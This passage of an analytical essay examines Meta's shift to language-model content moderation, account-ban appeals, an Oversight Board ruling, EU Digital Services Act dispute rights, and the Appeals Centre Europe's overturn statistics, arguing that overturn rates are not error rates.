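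The draft probably influences the arbitrator most in borderline cases. An arbitrator who finds a miscalculated payment has an obvious reason to correct it. But if the contract is ambiguous and the draft defends one reading well, a conscientious arbitrator may see no error to correct, even if they would have chosen the other reading without the draft. Awards could then become more consistent than those of arbitrators working alone, with the model deciding most of the close cases.

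## Social media bans and removals: who reviews the AI's decision

Social media platforms make far too many decisions for people to sign off on most of them, whereas an arbitrator who starts from an AI's draft still has to sign the award. A person may look at a case only if the user appeals. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that language models would take over more of the first decisions. Users therefore depend even more on a good appeal, which many say they didn't get.

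### What Meta gave to the models

Meta set out its plan on March 19 in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The models apply Meta's existing Community Standards and cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. People still write the rules, train and test the models, and make what Meta calls the most complex decisions. These include whether to inform the police and the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta will rely less on outside companies, which have included Accenture, to review posts.

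Meta says it will let the models make the first decision only where they have consistently outperformed its existing systems. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. Others found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of celebrity impersonation by 80%.

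Whether an account belongs to a celebrity is a question of fact, so these results reveal little about posts on which people who know the rules disagree. Meta's announcement gave no results for hate speech or harassment. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, asked the company to publish its tests, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Meta set up the board to review some of its decisions.

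In June the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises the report and adds that Meta wants models to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places the first half of the change in 2025, before the March announcement. One insider complained that the models still remove or hide harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta rejects the criticism.

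Meta's own tests found that the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. The error figure depends on who decides what counts as an error. Meta says it compares its models with its most experienced reviewers, and if it did so here, a model could score well on a borderline post simply by agreeing with them. Meta also trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so the models may have learned some of the reviewers' shared errors.

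Meta has since told its staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark. Different hate speech systems can give the same sentence very different scores, so this switch could change the decisions on many borderline posts even if the published rules stay the same.

### An appeal that ends in minutes

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram, with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells the story from a New York Times report. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

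Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. If so, these bans are not evidence against the new models. But the reply doesn't address the appeal, which the Hansons also had reason to complain about.

Similar complaints have followed. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) draws on Canadian press reports about Jasmine Ault, who lost a 20-year-old Facebook account in September. She could reach only chatbots, and Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal without ever telling her which rule the account had broken.

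Ault's experience is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that people make the final decision on such appeals. A person could reject an appeal within minutes, but probably not after reading it carefully. Meta may be referring only to a last stage that most appeals never reach, but it doesn't explain in its announcement what makes a decision final.

### The ban that the Oversight Board upheld

On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board published its first decision about a whole account, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Three others contained a sexual insult against her, an anti-gay slur aimed at politicians, and a photograph of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport.

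The Board agreed with the ban because of the two threats, which it found no reason to read as figurative. This was not a borderline case, so the decision offers little guidance on when a milder threat should lead to a ban. The Board's criticisms of Meta's procedure matter more for close cases, where mistakes are more likely.

Meta bans an account immediately for an "egregious" violation. For other violations, it may give the user a strike, which expires after a year, and it bans accounts that collect too many. "Severe" strikes have their own threshold. The Oversight Board found it hard to tell an egregious violation from a severe one, and found contradictions in the published rules. For example, a 30-day restriction on posting could follow five strikes according to one page and ten according to another.

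Instagram also has almost no penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend accounts there for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway. Meta had imposed this penalty on the banned account ten times.

The Board also warned that Meta's reviewers could reach very different outcomes from the same information, because they decide whether a violation is egregious using factors as broad as "user behavior and recent activity". It didn't measure how much reviewers differ, but it asked for more detailed criteria that still leave room for context.

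Both sides of this dispute had reason to complain about the procedure. Meta reviewed the threats only after the journalist contacted employees she knew, so someone without such contacts might have waited much longer. The man behind the account made no statement to the Board, because Meta had referred the case and he had not appealed. The Board can't yet accept appeals from users who have lost their accounts. More than 750 people sent comments on this case, and many said they didn't understand why Meta had banned them, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments.

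The Board concluded that an appeal is not effective if the same automated process reviews the same decision with the same inputs. It therefore wants users to be able to give written reasons, which change the inputs, and platforms to prioritise human review in what it calls edge cases.

Human review of appeals may be less expensive than it sounds. McConnell, writing as a member of the Board in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, says that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for entirely legitimate reasons. If it disables two billion and one owner in 1,000 appeals, reviewing the two million appeals for ten minutes each would take about 333,000 hours, or the work of roughly 200 full-time employees. If one owner in 100 appealed, Meta would need about 2,000. These appeal rates are invented, but even 2,000 reviewers looks affordable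 for a company of Meta's size, whereas reviewing every ban for ten minutes would take nearly 200,000.

McConnell also says platforms should tell users "whether and how AI was used" in reviewing their content and imposing penalties. A user who knows a model made the decision can at least ask for a person to review the decision. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered this and its other proposals as principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta.

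### Three steps under European law

The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so they have rights under the EU's Digital Services Act that Ault, in Toronto, does not have. The Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, restrict it or suspend an account. A user who has reported someone else's post can also challenge a decision to leave it up.

The first step is a statement of reasons. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post or account must tell the user what it did, which facts and which rule it relied on, and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose if it used automated means to make the decision, so European law already requires part of what the Oversight Board wants.

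Next, under Article 20, the user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform can't fully automate it. Supervising a decision doesn't necessarily mean making it, so a platform might argue that it complies if an employee approves a long list of the model's recommendations. But an employee who approves them without reading them adds nothing to the automated decision.

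A human reviewer also needs information the model didn't have. EUbusiness reported that in October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Under such a system, the reviewer gets the same post as the model and never learns, for example, that the user was quoting an insult to condemn it.

Finally, Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in eight countries. The service is usually free for users because the platforms pay for it. The platforms must engage with the body in good faith, but its decisions don't bind them. Users can also go to court, which costs more and usually takes longer.

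Most complaints never reach a dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. This helped the people who got their posts or accounts back. It is less clear what it implies about the platforms, since a high reversal rate can come from careless first decisions, careful reviews or both.

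### Seven thousand wins by default

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the disputed post and decides for itself whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favor without reviewing the content. If the post is still online, the Centre may instead review it through the user's link.

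The Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) lists 10,285 decisions.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the 2,907 decisions it could review. Users won 88% of the time if default decisions are included, but that figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content.

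The 59% is also an average over quite different disputes.

| What the platform did | Decisions reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Left a reported post up | About 2,160 | 63% |
| Removed a post | About 590 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Nearly three quarters of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a post taken down. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on online safety and the media submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre overturned 68% of those. Without those cases, the overall overturn rate would have been about 54%. A different mix of complainants would have produced a different overall rate, even if the platforms had behaved the same way.

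Under the rules on restricted goods and services, which cover things like drugs and firearms, the Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave a post up, which suggests that the platforms were too strict. The errors on hate speech went both ways, as the Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave posts up and 45% of removals. These figures cover only the cases that people chose to dispute, and some of the groups are small.

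Account suspensions are the weakest part of the system. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 (about 2%). Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the post, or sent only the user's profile text. Some platforms argued that repeatedly sharing prohibited content falls outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes. If Meta could most easily find the post when the violation was obvious, the 35% overturn rate would understate how often the other suspensions were wrong.

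The Centre also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or alleged child sexual abuse material, which include some of the most serious accusations and some of the easiest mistakes to explain. Many of the people who wrote to the Oversight Board said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted, and others said strangers had taken over their accounts.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

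Meta estimates how often it wrongly removes posts. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defined "enforcement precision" as the percentage of all removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, so about one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong. By contrast, the Appeals Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals and 47% of the Instagram removals it reviewed.

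Both sets of figures could be right. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 90,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 10% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones, a reviewer who never errs will see 9,000 wrong removals and 9,100 correct ones. The overturn rate will be almost 50%, although only 9% of all removals were wrong. If users appeal 3% of the correct removals instead, the overturn rate falls to about 25%, with the same number of mistakes.

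An outside body's overturn rate can fall even though users are better off. If a platform starts reversing its obvious mistakes after the first complaint, the cases that still reach the outside body will be harder, and the body will probably overturn a smaller share of them.

Some of the gap may also come from disagreement about borderline posts. The Appeals Centre might reverse a removal that Meta counts as correct, even if both judged it carefully. Meta's figure also relies on the company's own judgments of what was correct, and it covers only removals, so it doesn't count harmful posts that the company left up.

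An average can also hide short periods with many more errors. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta disclosed that a software bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in the third quarter of 2025, but that could still mean more than 100 million items.

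### A win that changes nothing

A user who wins by default learns only that the platform didn't supply the material. Nobody has examined the post, so the user gets no explanation of why the ban was wrong and has little to show a court. The platform doesn't have to restore the account. It also avoids a reasoned ruling against it, so a platform that doesn't intend to comply may see little reason to look for the material.

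Even after a full review, the result depends on the platform. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has two figures for the outcomes of its cases. One covers all cases that ended in line with its recommendation, including those where it agreed with the platform. The other covers only cases in which the complainant got what they wanted.

| Platform | Ended in line with the recommendation | Complainant got what they wanted |
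|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | Not given | 53% |
| Meta's platforms | About 13% | Below 7% |

Suppose User Rights decides 100 cases, siding with the platform in 30 and the user in 70. If the platform complies in 35 of those 70, the first figure is 65%, because it includes the 30 cases the platform won, and the second is 35%. Meta scored about 13% even on the first measure.

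These figures come from Eder and colleagues. Two of the five co-authors work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice. Both organisations could benefit if platforms cooperated more with dispute bodies. The figures are still worth considering because others can compare them with the platforms' own reports. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many of these decisions they carry out.

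Similarly, the Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in cases from the three organisations, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented. But some users do benefit. In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude in which the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the photo in March 2026. TikTok also told the Centre that it had implemented a decision in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech.

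The Centre says that in most of these cases platforms either rejected its decisions or didn't respond. Some refusals may be in good faith, since a platform can sincerely disagree about a borderline post, but it could then explain why.

### AI or human, alike or different

None of these figures separates decisions by AI from decisions by people, even though platforms have to tell each user about automation. The 59% is therefore not evidence against language models, and it doesn't show that human moderators would have done better. The effect of AI is even harder to judge because the Appeals Centre's figures end in March 2026, the month in which Meta announced its plan.

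The figures also don't show whether platforms treated similar posts alike, though one group of disputes offers some evidence. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many of them comments that compared Black players to monkeys. The Centre has reviewed 20 of these disputes and found that Meta should have removed the post in each case.

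Instagram may have left up nearly every comment of this kind, which would make it consistent but wrong. Or it may have removed 95% of them, and Vigilia Tech found some of the rest. To tell which happened, a researcher would need to know about the comments that Instagram removed, and nobody had a reason to send those to the Centre. Meta could test this itself by finding near-copies of each post that an outside body has ruled on and checking what happened to them.

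The dispute bodies may also be inconsistent with one another. User Rights rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of the cases where it carried out a substantive legal review, while the Appeals Centre did so in 59%. The two bodies may apply the rules differently or receive different cases. The question matters because users can choose which certified body to ask, but answering it would require sending the same files to both.

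### Accuracy and legitimacy

Meta defends its models mainly by saying that they make fewer mistakes. In *Content moderation by LLM* (2025), Tao Huang argues that platforms govern their users and should be judged mainly on whether their decisions are legitimate, rather than on accuracy. For Huang, legitimacy in easy cases requires accuracy, speed and transparency. In hard cases it requires reasoned justification and a chance for users to take part. Huang expects greater accuracy to matter less than the other ways models can help: sorting hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, finding context for human reviewers and helping users participate.

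The argument is strongest for borderline posts. If competent reviewers who know the policy split evenly on a joke, no one can show that a model was wrong to remove it, and a test of accuracy can only measure whether the decision matched the judgment of whoever wrote the answer key. The Instagram case also supports Huang. Meta reached the right result, but the Oversight Board found faults in its process that a test counting only correct bans would have missed.

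Parts of legitimacy can be counted, just as errors can, despite the objection that it is vague. A platform could report how often it names the post and the rule behind a ban, how many appeals are read by a person, and how often it sends a file to an outside reviewer. Meta's 2% rate of outside review for suspended accounts is very poor, however accurate its models may be.

A more serious problem is that good reasons don't guarantee equal treatment. A platform could meet Huang's criteria for hard cases and still give two people opposite verdicts on the same joke, so the criteria would need to include consistency. The explanations would also have to reflect how the AI actually reached its decisions.

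Huang's division also depends on recognising hard cases before deciding them. Constantin reports that Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Meta restored the accounts only after the New York Times intervened. Prohibited material on an account may look like an easy case for a ban, but once the hacking is known, it is an easy case for clearing the owner. The system needed Rodney's explanation to take the hacking into account. Platforms should therefore let users explain themselves in every case that could end in a ban, including those a model has classified as easy.
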